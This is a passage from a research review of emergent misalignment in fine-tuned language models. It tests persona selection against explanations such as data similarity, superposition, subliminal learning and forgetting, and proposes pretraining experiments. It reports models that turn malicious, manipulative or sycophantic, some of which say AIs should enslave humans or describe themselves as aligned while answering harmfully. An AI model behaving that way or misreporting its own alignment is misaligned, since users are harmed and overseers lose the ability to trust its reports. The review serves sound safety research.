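Under the mixture formula, the fine-tuning should have favoured Ducky, who has no known interest in whisky, and made the new character less likely, because that character doesn't talk like a rubber duck. The model seems instead to have followed links between traits, from the rubber-duck style to the view of friendship and from there to whisky. Persona selection could still explain this if the two characters had merged into one, but the model would then have selected a character that no document described.

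### Dark personalities

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared the traits that appear together in models with those that appear together in people. The Dark Triad consists of Machiavellianism (a tendency towards strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on between 36 and about 140 questionnaire items, answered as someone with an extreme form of the relevant trait would. They then gave the models a different Dark Triad questionnaire and tests of empathy, moral judgement and deception, which 318 people had also taken.

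The table shows how much each kind of training raised the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, above those of the original models.

| Trait in the training data | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |
| All three | +1.26 | +1.11 | +1.41 |

All the dark traits rose whichever one the researchers trained, and psychopathy always rose most, partly because it started lowest. These traits are correlated in people too, so persona selection predicts that training one would raise the others somewhat. But if training on narcissism had selected a recognisable narcissist, we would expect narcissism to rise more than psychopathy. The models seem to have become darker in general, with only a weak tendency towards the particular trait in the data.

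Some finer details match the human data. The narcissistic models scored higher than the originals on cognitive empathy, the ability to recognise what others feel (4.16 against 3.62), and narcissistic people also scored higher than other people. This is more informative than a rise in bad behaviour, because a model that had become worse at everything would not improve on this test. However, the models' training data presumably included descriptions of the Dark Triad, so they could be reproducing a textbook account of a narcissist.

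In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared training on an explicit character with training on incorrect advice. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and cars as an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant, and fine-tuned two open models on the replies. Models trained on the evil replies showed much more malicious intent on other subjects than models trained on incorrect advice, which scored near zero. Training on incorrect advice also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, which the evil replies left almost unchanged.

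This fits the idea that clearer evidence of a character has a broader effect, and shows that the malice did not come from a loss of knowledge. But the instructions to GPT-5 specified "overt malice", so the training answers already contained the trait that spread. The experiment therefore shows that one trait can spread across subjects, but doesn't show that training on one trait also produces the others that usually appear with it. The contrast may also be unusually large, because wrong advice from the same source had made GPT-4o strongly misaligned in OpenAI's experiments.

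### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

If a model has taken on a malicious character, one might expect it to describe itself as malicious. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They asked each model 350 questions on sensitive subjects, repeating each question ten times. They also showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions, one describing an aligned AI system and the other a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more.

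The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description 96 to 100% of the time. For 87 to 93% of the questions, at least one of their ten answers was harmful. Weckauff and colleagues call these coherent personas. The models trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice had inverted personas, meaning that they always chose the aligned description but still gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions respectively.

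In another test, each model saw one of its own answers, harmful or harmless, beside an invented answer of the opposite kind, and picked the one it would be more likely to give. The financial-advice model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its own harmful ones 14%. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same difference, but it was smaller.

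Whether a dataset produced a coherent persona may depend more on how people wrote it than on its subject. All three datasets that produced coherent personas came from Edward Turner's team, and the other three came from elsewhere.

In GPT-4.1 models, by contrast, Vaugrante and colleagues found that self-assessment correlated with harmfulness across 15 models (rank correlation 0.79). The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because self-description moved part of the way towards misalignment in both. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully misaligned, the GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code rated themselves 0.36 on average. The inverted Qwen models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, up from 0.04 before fine-tuning, but this shift did not show when they had to choose between two descriptions.

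### When every character becomes cruder

If fine-tuning only selected a villain persona, the model should still be able to play other characters as well as before. For *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente had models answer 30 questions about moral values as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. They repeated each question ten times.

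Originally, 19% of GPT-4o's ratings were at either end of the scale. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code, so the rise after harmless training was more than half as large. The difference between the two kinds of training was clearer on a personality questionnaire, where extreme ratings rose from 30% to 60% after insecure code and fell slightly, to 27%, after secure code.

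The characters' answers also became less stable. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, a character's repeated answers to the same question differed by at least four points out of five in 109 of 3,000 cases. This happened in two cases after training on secure code and in none before training. A general loss of ability doesn't seem to be the cause, because none of the four models tested became detectably worse at a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple task with the same response format.

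Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, meaning the model gets worse at representing characters and keeping them distinct. "Collapse" may be too strong, because the characters' average answers moved further apart, as one would expect if the model used only the ends of the scale. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code, but the effect was small in most layers. In the final layer, the effective number of directions fell by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code.

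In another of their results, the original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters. The insecure-code models, answering as themselves, mostly rated all the moral values highly, including those two. This difference bears on which character the training selects, though a habit of agreeing strongly with everything would also produce high ratings throughout.

### Lying and self-deceiving characters

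A defender of persona selection could say that the inverted models adopted the persona of a liar, but this would explain only part of their behavior. A liar fits the insecure-code dataset, where the assistant never mentions the security flaws, and would also claim to care about fairness. But a competent liar would not tell users that AIs should enslave humans or rate its own alignment at 40 out of 100, as the insecure-code version of GPT-4o did.

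Self-deception doesn't seem to explain the inverted models well, even though plenty of people hold cruel opinions and consider themselves decent. One of the misaligned descriptions that Weckauff and colleagues give as an example is of an assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary. It states opinions without calling the assistant evil, so a person who sincerely held those opinions should have recognised themselves in it. They should also have recognised their own harmful answers. If the inverted models were unaware of the harm they did, they should have underestimated it more than the coherent models did, but the two groups predicted the harmfulness scores of their answers about equally badly.

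Someone could fit either reply to any result by choosing the character after seeing how the models describe themselves. For example, an honest villain would explain the financial-advice model, and a dishonest one would explain the security model. The reply that the character is a liar can be tested only if someone first rates how well the examples in each dataset conceal their harm, then uses those ratings to predict which models will deny being misaligned.

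Marks and colleagues suggest instead that some inconsistent behaviour comes from a model trying and failing to portray a consistent character. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They compare this to an actor who has received contradictory stage directions. This explanation can fit almost any inconsistent behaviour unless it implies that more capable models portray more coherent characters. The weaker split in the larger Llama model is consistent with that implication, but Llama and Qwen differ in more than size.

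### Several characters taking turns

A mixture of personas can explain more of the mismatch than the two groups' scores suggest. If a model gives a harmful answer to every question with the same probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A p of only about 30% would produce the security model's 97%, and about 10% would produce the insecure-code model's 65%. Weckauff and colleagues took the majority choice from ten runs for each pair of descriptions. A villain persona that answered 30% of the time would win that vote for only about 5% of the pairs, so a model could often produce harmful answers and still almost always choose the aligned description.

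By the same calculation, however, the coherent models' 87 to 93% would require a p of only about 18 to 23%, so they too should have chosen the aligned description. A mixture of one honest villain and one ordinary assistant can explain both groups only if the coherent models were much more harmful on a typical single answer, but Weckauff and colleagues describe the two groups' rates as comparable.

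Adding a third character, who does harm but claims to be good, removes the difficulty. With enough characters, a mixture can match any set of averages, but it still predicts how traits combine within a conversation. If the user asks the model what kind of AI it is right after it answers a question, a mixture of honest villains and ordinary assistants should produce a misaligned self-description far more often when that answer was harmful than when it was harmless. The studies described here did not report this comparison.

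### Selecting traits instead of characters

The remaining possibility is that fine-tuning selects traits separately, so a model can become harmful without changing how it describes itself. Weckauff and colleagues favour this explanation for the inverted models. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model. This shows that the two traits could change separately, but it can't explain why they did so in only half the models, because the directions were just as separate in the coherent ones. Directions chosen at random would also be expected to lie nearly at right angles.

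Some evidence also suggests that different traits spread in different ways. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured the same trait on other subjects. Unsafe advice generally spread less when they changed only three late layers than when they changed only three early ones. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference. Each of their "personas" is a single trait, so the experiment can't show whether a whole character would spread as a unit.

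The claim that training can select any trait separately fits every result described here, including the coherent models, so it predicts nothing. It becomes testable if we assume that traits are linked, and that the link between two traits is stronger the more often they occur together in the pretraining text. Training on one trait should then bring out the traits most strongly linked to it the most. It can also bring out traits that never appear in the same document as the trained one, as it did with the rubber duck and the whisky.

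This version keeps most of the hybrid account. The model would still learn the traits and the links between them from many documents, and a small dataset would still determine which traits the assistant shows. A persona would then be a cluster of strongly linked traits, with no sharp boundary between one character and the next. Inverted models would be unsurprising if the link between doing harm and admitting to it is weak in what people write, but none of these studies measured that link.

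## Can the same results be explained without personas?

If a persona is only a cluster of traits that often occur together, simpler links between behaviours might explain emergent misalignment just as well. Harmful behaviour might spread because test questions resemble the training data, because a general habit is easier to learn than a narrow one, because features overlap inside the model, or because machine-written text carries hidden signals. Some researchers also doubt that the standard tests can distinguish between these explanations.

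### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues regard emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation. They took prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 that a model told to be evil had answered harmfully. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure each prompt's distance from the training data, defined as 1 minus its cosine similarity with the average training prompt. GPT-5.4 then rated the "evilness" of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100. More distant prompts drew less evil answers, and the average rank correlation was −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the prompts alone don't produce the pattern.

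A small calculation shows how this could happen without a persona. Suppose that the harmfulness of a reply is w · h, where h is the prompt's activation and w starts at zero. If gradient descent finds the smallest w that gives a score of 1 to training prompts with activation h₀, then w = h₀ / ‖h₀‖². Another prompt whose activation has the same length then scores:

w · h = cos(h, h₀)

Harmfulness reaches every prompt in proportion to its similarity to the training data, and nothing in the calculation stands for a character.

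The correlation of −0.73 makes distance look like a better predictor for individual prompts than it is. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20, correlated the group averages, and reported the layer with the best result. Averaging removes most of the scatter. If the relationship is linear with independent scatter and every group has 20 prompts, −0.73 between groups corresponds to about −0.23 between individual prompts, so distance would explain roughly 5% of the variation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* used a more flexible method to predict the scores of individual questions from activations before fine-tuning, and explained 20 to 50% of the variation. How a model represents a question before fine-tuning therefore matters, but distance alone is a crude summary of that representation.

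### Changing the format

The similarity account predicts that the form of the training data matters as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice. In the advice version of one medical example, the assistant tells a blood donor that taking up exercise disqualifies them for six months. In the code version, it completes a function that applies the same false rule. Changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that advice, which looks more like the test questions, has the stronger effect.

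A defender of persona selection can easily explain the result for the medical data. Telling a worried donor something false is better evidence of a bad character than writing a wrong rule in a function, which could be a bug. This explanation works less well for the dataset of eccentric tastes. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns out-of-tune recorder solos. This reveals about as much about the assistant's taste as the original answer did, yet the effect still fell.

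Format also affects which internal direction corresponds to the misalignment. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that directions extracted from models trained on different harmful datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and concluded that misaligned models converge on a shared direction. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports similar convergence in the weight changes from different narrow tasks, and finds that models interpolated between these changes stayed coherent and broadly misaligned.

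Li and colleagues found convergence only among datasets with similar formats:

| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and eccentric tastes | 0.80 |
| OLMo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| OLMo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
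| OLMo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

The first and third rows are the hardest to explain by persona selection. Dangerous medical advice and harmless musical tastes gave nearly the same direction, while the same medical advice in two formats gave rather different ones. In OLMo trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. Evidently, no single "evil" direction is strengthened by every harmful dataset. Persona selection doesn't require one, since a careless doctor and a saboteur are different characters, but it does require some explanation of why the medical advice and the musical tastes gave such similar directions.

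### Could a persona fade with distance?

Li and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models only told to be evil or shown eight evil answers. On 2,000 unfiltered prompts, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 for models told to be evil, and +0.43 for those shown evil answers. They treat this difference as evidence against a change of persona.

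Results differed widely among the four models, which the averages don't show. When told to be evil, Gemma had a correlation of +0.69 and OLMo one of −0.66, about as strong as OLMo's −0.65 after fine-tuning. An evil persona can therefore produce the same distance pattern in at least one model. The comparison also treats the system prompt and the insecure code as equivalent evidence about the assistant, but the prompt applies to the whole conversation, whereas the code shows how the assistant behaves when somebody asks for code. Even if fine-tuning on insecure code selects a persona, the effect might therefore be stronger on tasks similar to coding than on unrelated ones.

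In the mixture formula, this reply means that the villain's weight falls as the prompt becomes less like the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found this behavior in models whose misalignment returned when the prompt resembled the training data. But if a persona's weight can vary freely from prompt to prompt, the persona explanation can fit any pattern of results.

This reply can be tested by measuring several untrained traits at once. Suppose the villain always shows contempt for the user and praises dictators half the time, and no other character does either. If his weight is 40% near the training data and 10% far from it, contempt should fall from 40% to 10% and praise for dictators from 20% to 5%. The ratio stays at two to one because one character produces both traits. If each trait instead spreads by its own similarities, the ratio can change. Li and colleagues measured only an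 evilness score, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

A second test keeps the harmful text the same and changes who is speaking. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) did this in prompts, presenting harmful answers either as the assistant's own earlier replies or as a document. In a sample that people also checked, the judge rated 27.5% of answers misaligned after financial replies and 26.3% after sports replies, but none after the corresponding documents. Models would behave this way if they treated the text as evidence about the assistant, which could also explain why *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* failed to misalign models with web pages about villains. But as with other bad examples in prompts, the models may only have been continuing a run of bad replies.

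Similarity also doesn't explain why it matters whether the training answers are good or bad. Li and colleagues calculated distance mainly from the prompts, so it is the same in both cases. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* paired 12 harmful datasets with controls that had the same prompts but good answers, and the controls produced almost no misalignment. Distance can help predict where a change will appear, but it can't predict that learning to write insecure code will produce contempt for humanity rather than, for example, unsafe recipes.

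If similarity fully explained the results, that would support the fine-tuning form of the concentrated account. Removing malicious characters from the pretraining corpus should then make little difference, as long as the model still represented the questions the same way.

### Why the general solution may be easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compares two ways a model can fit the same bad examples. The model can learn to give bad advice in general, or only on the subject in the training data. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the parameters fits the examples well, and stable if small disturbances don't undo it.

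The earlier calculation can illustrate efficiency. Suppose finance and medical prompts share a component of length 2, and each subject also has its own component of length 1. A finance prompt is then (2, 1, 0) and a medical prompt is (2, 0, 1). The table compares choices of w that give finance prompts the full harmfulness score of 1.

| What the model learns | Finance score | Medicine score | Length of w |
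|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest change that fits the finance examples | 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Bad advice in both subjects | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Bad advice in finance only | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Making the model bad at everything requires a change barely larger than the smallest one. The change needed to make it bad only at finance is two-thirds larger than the smallest, because the model has to learn the bad behaviour and also learn to cancel it everywhere else.

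This explanation is compatible with persona selection unless one adds a further claim to it. It explains why training arrives at a general solution, and persona selection is an account of what that solution is. If the shared component is the model's representation of who is speaking, the general solution requires little change to the model, because the model already uses that representation for every subject. Adding GPT-4o's toxic persona feature lowers the loss on bad advice, which is direct evidence that at least one such solution exists.

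Testing a model pretrained without text about malicious people could distinguish the two accounts. If the model learned the general solution just as easily, that ease would come from the network or the examples, which would favour the fine-tuning form of the concentrated account. If the general solution became harder to learn, that would favour the hybrid account. Until someone runs this comparison, the ease of learning the general solution doesn't favour either account.

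DeepSeek-V3.1 learned most of the insecure-code task before it became detectably misaligned, which is evidence against any claim that the general solution is always easier. In the calculation, if the shared component had a length of 0.5 instead of 2, the smallest change that fitted the training data would raise the score on the other subject to only 0.2. Requests to complete a Python template probably share less with ordinary questions than requests for financial advice do, so a narrow habit would be easier to learn from insecure code.

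### Features that lie close together

A model can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions can't then all be at right angles. If fine-tuning pushes the activations by an amount ε along the direction of one feature, the reading along another feature's direction changes by:

ε × cos(angle between the two directions)

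A toxic feature at a cosine of 0.3 to the trained feature would therefore receive 30% of the push, even if the training data contained nothing toxic. Gouki Minegishi and colleagues use this kind of geometry to explain emergent misalignment. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, their 2026 results show that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause this misalignment when its features lie close to toxic features.

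It is hard to say why the features are close. A model may place "hidden security flaw" near "malicious intent" because the two appear together in what people write. The geometry would then be how the model represents the link between traits, and a persona could be a group of neighbouring features. But if the features are close only because the model has to fit many of them into limited space, the harm would spread for reasons unrelated to character. Researchers could test this by finding a feature that lies near toxic ones but has an unrelated meaning, then training the model on data that strengthens it. This should cause misalignment only if accidental closeness is enough.

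Some indirect evidence suggests that most features don't spill over this way. In three models, Vetter, Kaczér and their co-authors steered with 50 random features from the 200 that had risen most after harmful fine-tuning. For each feature they tested, they recorded the highest misalignment rate it produced while the model stayed coherent. These rates averaged 0.06 to 0.2% for the random features, depending on the model, and 2.2 to 4.6% for features chosen for meanings such as jailbreaks and manipulation. This is not a direct test, because they did not choose the random features for their closeness to toxic ones.

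The geometric explanation supports the hybrid account in either case. The model needs pretraining text to form its toxic features, and a small dataset determines which features fine-tuning strengthens. But the explanation does not require whole characters, since the dataset could select one feature and strengthen nearby features with it.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same model without the instruction, on about 10,000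 of the lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat".

This challenges persona selection because lists of numbers don't portray anybody. If a small dataset can change a trait in this way, then the change in a model's character after training on 6,000 examples doesn't show that the model inferred anything about who wrote them.

But subliminal learning is a poor explanation for emergent misalignment in general. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends on training with low-rank adapters. It was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Li and colleagues trained all the weights in each of their 12 combinations of model and dataset and still got emergent misalignment. Subliminal learning also works between closely related models, whereas training on text written by Claude or GPT-4o has caused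 misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

Human-written data provides a further check, because no teacher model could have hidden a signal in it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* trained models on either the highest-voted or the most down-voted answers to chemistry questions from a Stack Exchange archive. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the down-voted answers caused more. These were human replies to people's questions, so the effect doesn't require machine-written data, and the web pages about villains more likely failed because of their form than because people had written them.

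Some details of subliminal learning look like learning about a character. Qwen's default system prompt begins by identifying the model as Qwen. When Nief and colleagues trained Qwen under that prompt on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, Qwen named wolves in up to 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the system prompt during testing, the same trained model named wolves in 12.9% of answers. Switching on the trained adapters only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for the two animals they tested this way. When the prompt used in both training and testing had the name "Claude" instead, the model named wolves up to 75.8% of the time, but when the prompt had no name, the rate stayed close to its level before training.

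The mixture formula allows for this, because a difference in probability counts as evidence even if no person could notice it. A wolf-lover might be slightly more likely than others to continue a list with 412. But the evidence in the numbers is the same whichever weights a researcher trains, so this explanation doesn't account for why the effect disappears when all the weights can change.

If subliminal learning did explain emergent misalignment, it would support a version of the hybrid account in which the examples select a trait without illustrating it. The small training dataset contained only numbers, so the student's joke about cats came from pretraining, but the dataset caused the student to make it.

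### Misalignment from harmless data

The misalignment caused by the highest-voted chemistry answers raises another possibility, that any unusual fine-tuning makes a model forget some of its safety training. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, call for controls that would detect this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 harmless statements of unpopular tastes, and separately on 200 correct, harmless answers that all referred to excrement. On the standard eight questions, 5.9% of the first model's coherent answers and 4.5% of the second's were misaligned.

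One could invent a character to explain almost any strange dataset. For example, a defender of persona selection can say that someone who brings up manure unprompted is trying to annoy people, which may be true. A better test would use stranger data that implies no personality, such as correct answers in an unusual file format.

Forgetting probably explains only part of the effect. Vetter, Kaczér and their co-authors used the same Llama model, questions and judge model, and found misalignment rates of 23 to 27% after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and at most 0.4% after training on good advice on the same subjects. The two studies trained the model differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that odd, harmless data produces perhaps a fifth as much misalignment as harmful advice.

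Two results count against forgetting as the whole explanation. Pure forgetting would support the diffuse account, because the bad behaviour would be a tendency learned from countless pretraining documents, and fine-tuning would only uncover it. A misaligned model should then give bad answers to the same questions as the base model. But on 320 questions designed to provoke harmful answers, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found an average correlation of 0.30 between the two models' scores, so the base model's scores explain about 9% of the variation. The other result is the original study's comparison with a jailbroken model.

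### How reliable are the tests?

Gupta and colleagues object to how emergent misalignment is measured, and their objection applies to persona selection and rival explanations alike. Many studies use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. The judge model's usual instructions also include the sentence "I am worried it might be harmful for humans", which may encourage the judge to find harm.

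Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers in different ways, and the misalignment rate for the model trained on unpopular tastes ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Some of this variation came from the choice of judge, and much of the rest from whether an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned, which matters because judges tend to give round numbers. For a model trained on bad legal advice, counting those scores as misaligned raised the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%. When they instead averaged all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, the rate was 32.7% whether or not a score of 30 counted.

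Judges can also mistake a change of style for a change of character. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, trained a model on fiction and found that it answered serious questions in the style of a story. The judge often marked these answers as misaligned. In another case, a small model gave a dangerous answer because it didn't know enough about electrical outlets.

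These problems affect absolute rates much more than comparisons within a study. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five different cut-offs to about 509,000 scored answers, and in over 96% of 75 comparisons the difference had the same direction at every cut-off. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), the alignment scores from three judges correlated at about 0.95. Language-model judges could agree because they share a bias, and comparisons with people have given mixed results. The judge in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* agreed closely with human raters (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the evilness scores in Li and colleagues' study correlated at only 0.60 with human scores.

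Poorly matched datasets may be a more serious problem for the evidence about personas. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted becoming misaligned a second time. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They also saw a sudden change of direction in the adapter's weights during the first round of training but not in later rounds. Such changes did not consistently correspond to changes in behaviour.

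This weakens the arguments for selection based on how quickly good data reverses misalignment and how suddenly misalignment appears. It is less relevant to OpenAI's observation that health advice removed a model's malice but left more of its insecure coding, because a difference in length wouldn't obviously affect the two habits differently.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, whose authors include three of Gupta's colleagues, tries to fix several of these faults. Its benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It leaves out items on the same subject as the training data, and it measures each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

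Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of tests before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards, Δ is the increase (0.17) divided by the largest increase possible (0.40), or about 0.43. Averaged over 13 harmful datasets and all eight behaviours, Δ ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost some general ability, however. Emergent misalignment therefore still appears under better controls in most of the models, but not all.

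The standard questions measured the overall size of the change fairly well but were poor at showing which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the behaviours. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions across the eight models, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18. A single villain persona that varied only in strength would not produce such varied profiles. Several different personas could, and so could traits that spread separately, so a study that reports only one misalignment rate leaves out much of the information needed to distinguish personas from other explanations.

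## Which experiments would tell the three accounts apart?

Most of the evidence about personas comes from experiments that changed models' fine-tuning data or activations but not their pretraining data. The three accounts disagree about both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the most useful experiments either change both stages or measure what a base model has learned before fine-tuning. Researchers have already run parts of several such experiments, mostly with small models or well-behaved characters.

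### Pretraining with and without a persona

The four-condition comparison requires two corpora that differ only in whether they contain the material for a persona. A laboratory could run it as follows:

1. Choose a persona, and list its traits and the prompts that will test for them.
2. Remove the persona's material from one copy of the corpus and replace it with the same amount of other text.
3. Pretrain a model on each corpus from the same starting parameters, and give both the same post-training.
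4. Check that the two models have similar general ability, and that no prompt on the list gets the filtered model to play the persona.
5. Fine-tune one copy of each model on the selecting data and another on good answers to the same prompts.

Step 2 takes a lot of work even for a narrow subject. Tice and colleagues designed their blocklist to catch all 230 documents that they had labelled as depicting hostile AIs or similar beings, while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. They replaced the removed text by repeating documents they had kept. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven ability tests and the unfiltered one 0.49, so removing a lot of text need not make a model noticeably less capable. Minder and colleagues left harmful documents in the data for one comparison model but switched off learning on them, which kept every batch identical to those in the ordinary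 run.

Step 4 is necessary because a model can learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, and models still learned the construction from related ones. If the filtered model could still play the villain, then broad misalignment in that model would not be evidence against the hybrid account.

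The hybrid account would be wrong if the filtered model failed every attempt to make it play the persona, learned the narrow task as well as the unfiltered model, and then showed the persona's other traits just as strongly. The fine-tuning form of the concentrated account would then be right. The diffuse account would gain support if the unfiltered model showed those traits without any selecting data.

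Another way to remove a persona is to keep all its traits in the corpus but stop them from occurring in the same writers. Joshi, Rando and colleagues did this with arithmetic in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). They pretrained tiny four-layer models on equations by simulated writers, where each operator had a correct meaning and an incorrect one. In one corpus, some writers used the correct meaning of every operator 80 to 100% of the time, while others did so at most 20% of the time. In the other, each writer was reliable about different operators, so no writer was truthful in general.

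The corpora also included new writers who used only some of the operators. When the corpus contained generally truthful writers, the model predicted that a new writer who had been truthful so far would also be truthful with the operators that writer had not used. Without generally truthful writers, its predictions were erratic. A group of writers with correlated traits therefore made the broad generalisation possible, as the hybrid account requires. However, the evidence about the new writers was part of pretraining, so the experiment had no separate selecting dataset.

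In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues did use a small dataset to fine-tune the assistant Alpaca. Training it on truthful answers to questions that invite misconceptions raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while training it on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. About 160 truthful examples worked as well as four times that number. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, so the gain did not come from practice at answering questions. A full test would combine the two experiments by fine-tuning both models whose corpora contained truthful people and models whose corpora didn't.

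### Removing the material in steps

To find out how much of a persona's material a model needs, researchers would remove 90%, 99%, 99.9% and then all of it from the pretraining data. After each removal, they would pretrain a new model, fine-tune copies on selecting datasets of different sizes, and record how many examples it takes for half the answers to show the persona.

The table uses the earlier invented figures (a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 0.01 nats of evidence per example). The two hybrid columns differ in whether fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule or plain gradient descent.

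| Material removed | Hybrid, Bayes' rule | Hybrid, plain gradient descent | Concentrated, fine-tuning form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 691 | 691 | 691 |
| 90% | 921 | About 6,900 | 691 |
| 99% | 1,151 | About 69,000 | 691 |
| 99.9% | 1,382 | About 690,000 | 691 |
| All | No number is enough | No number is enough | 691 |

The gradient-descent column is scaled to start at the same number, so only its growth is meaningful. The hybrid account allows either pattern of growth but requires a break in the last row. If the model needed about as many examples after complete removal as before, the hybrid account would be wrong about that persona. The diffuse account's main prediction is about models that have had no selecting data. If 20% of their answers originally showed the trait, and influence is proportional to quantity, the rate should fall to about 2% after the first removal and 0.2% after the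 second.

Repeating each removal with a different random choice of documents would test the few-documents form of the concentrated account. If any one of five documents were enough to sustain a persona, a random 90% removal would delete all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the persona would be missing in those runs and intact in the rest. If the persona depended on many thousands of documents, the runs would give similar results.

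Askin and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment, using an artificial language. The share of "misaligned" answers in their pretraining data varied only threefold, far too little to distinguish the columns above, and was never zero. But their method takes little compute. The model was the size of the smallest GPT-2, it read about 250 million tokens, and the harmful fine-tuning took eight steps of 16 examples. It would be easy to add corpora with shares of 1%, 0.1% and zero.

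Their results also suggest two precautions. The first is to report the rate in the trained area as well as the spread, because stronger learning of the narrow behaviour can also increase the spread. On the hardest task, the spread grew even as a share of the rate in the trained area, from 20% to 37%. The second is not to assume that removing a subject from pretraining also removes a way of behaving, which the model may have learned elsewhere. When Askin and colleagues left out two subject areas altogether, fine-tuning still raised misaligned answers there by 21 to 37 percentage points in one test.

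### Invented characters with swapped traits

Invented characters avoid the problem of finding every villain in a corpus, because the model can learn about them only from passages that the researchers wrote. Suppose there are two such people, Velk and Ondra. Velk measures time in candles ("let it simmer for half a candle"), and Ondra measures it in heartbeats. One of them recommends pears whenever food comes up, and the other recommends turnips. The researchers scatter thousands of short passages about them through two otherwise identical corpora:

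| Corpus | Velk | Ondra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candles and pears | Heartbeats and turnips |
| 2 | Candles and turnips | Heartbeats and pears |

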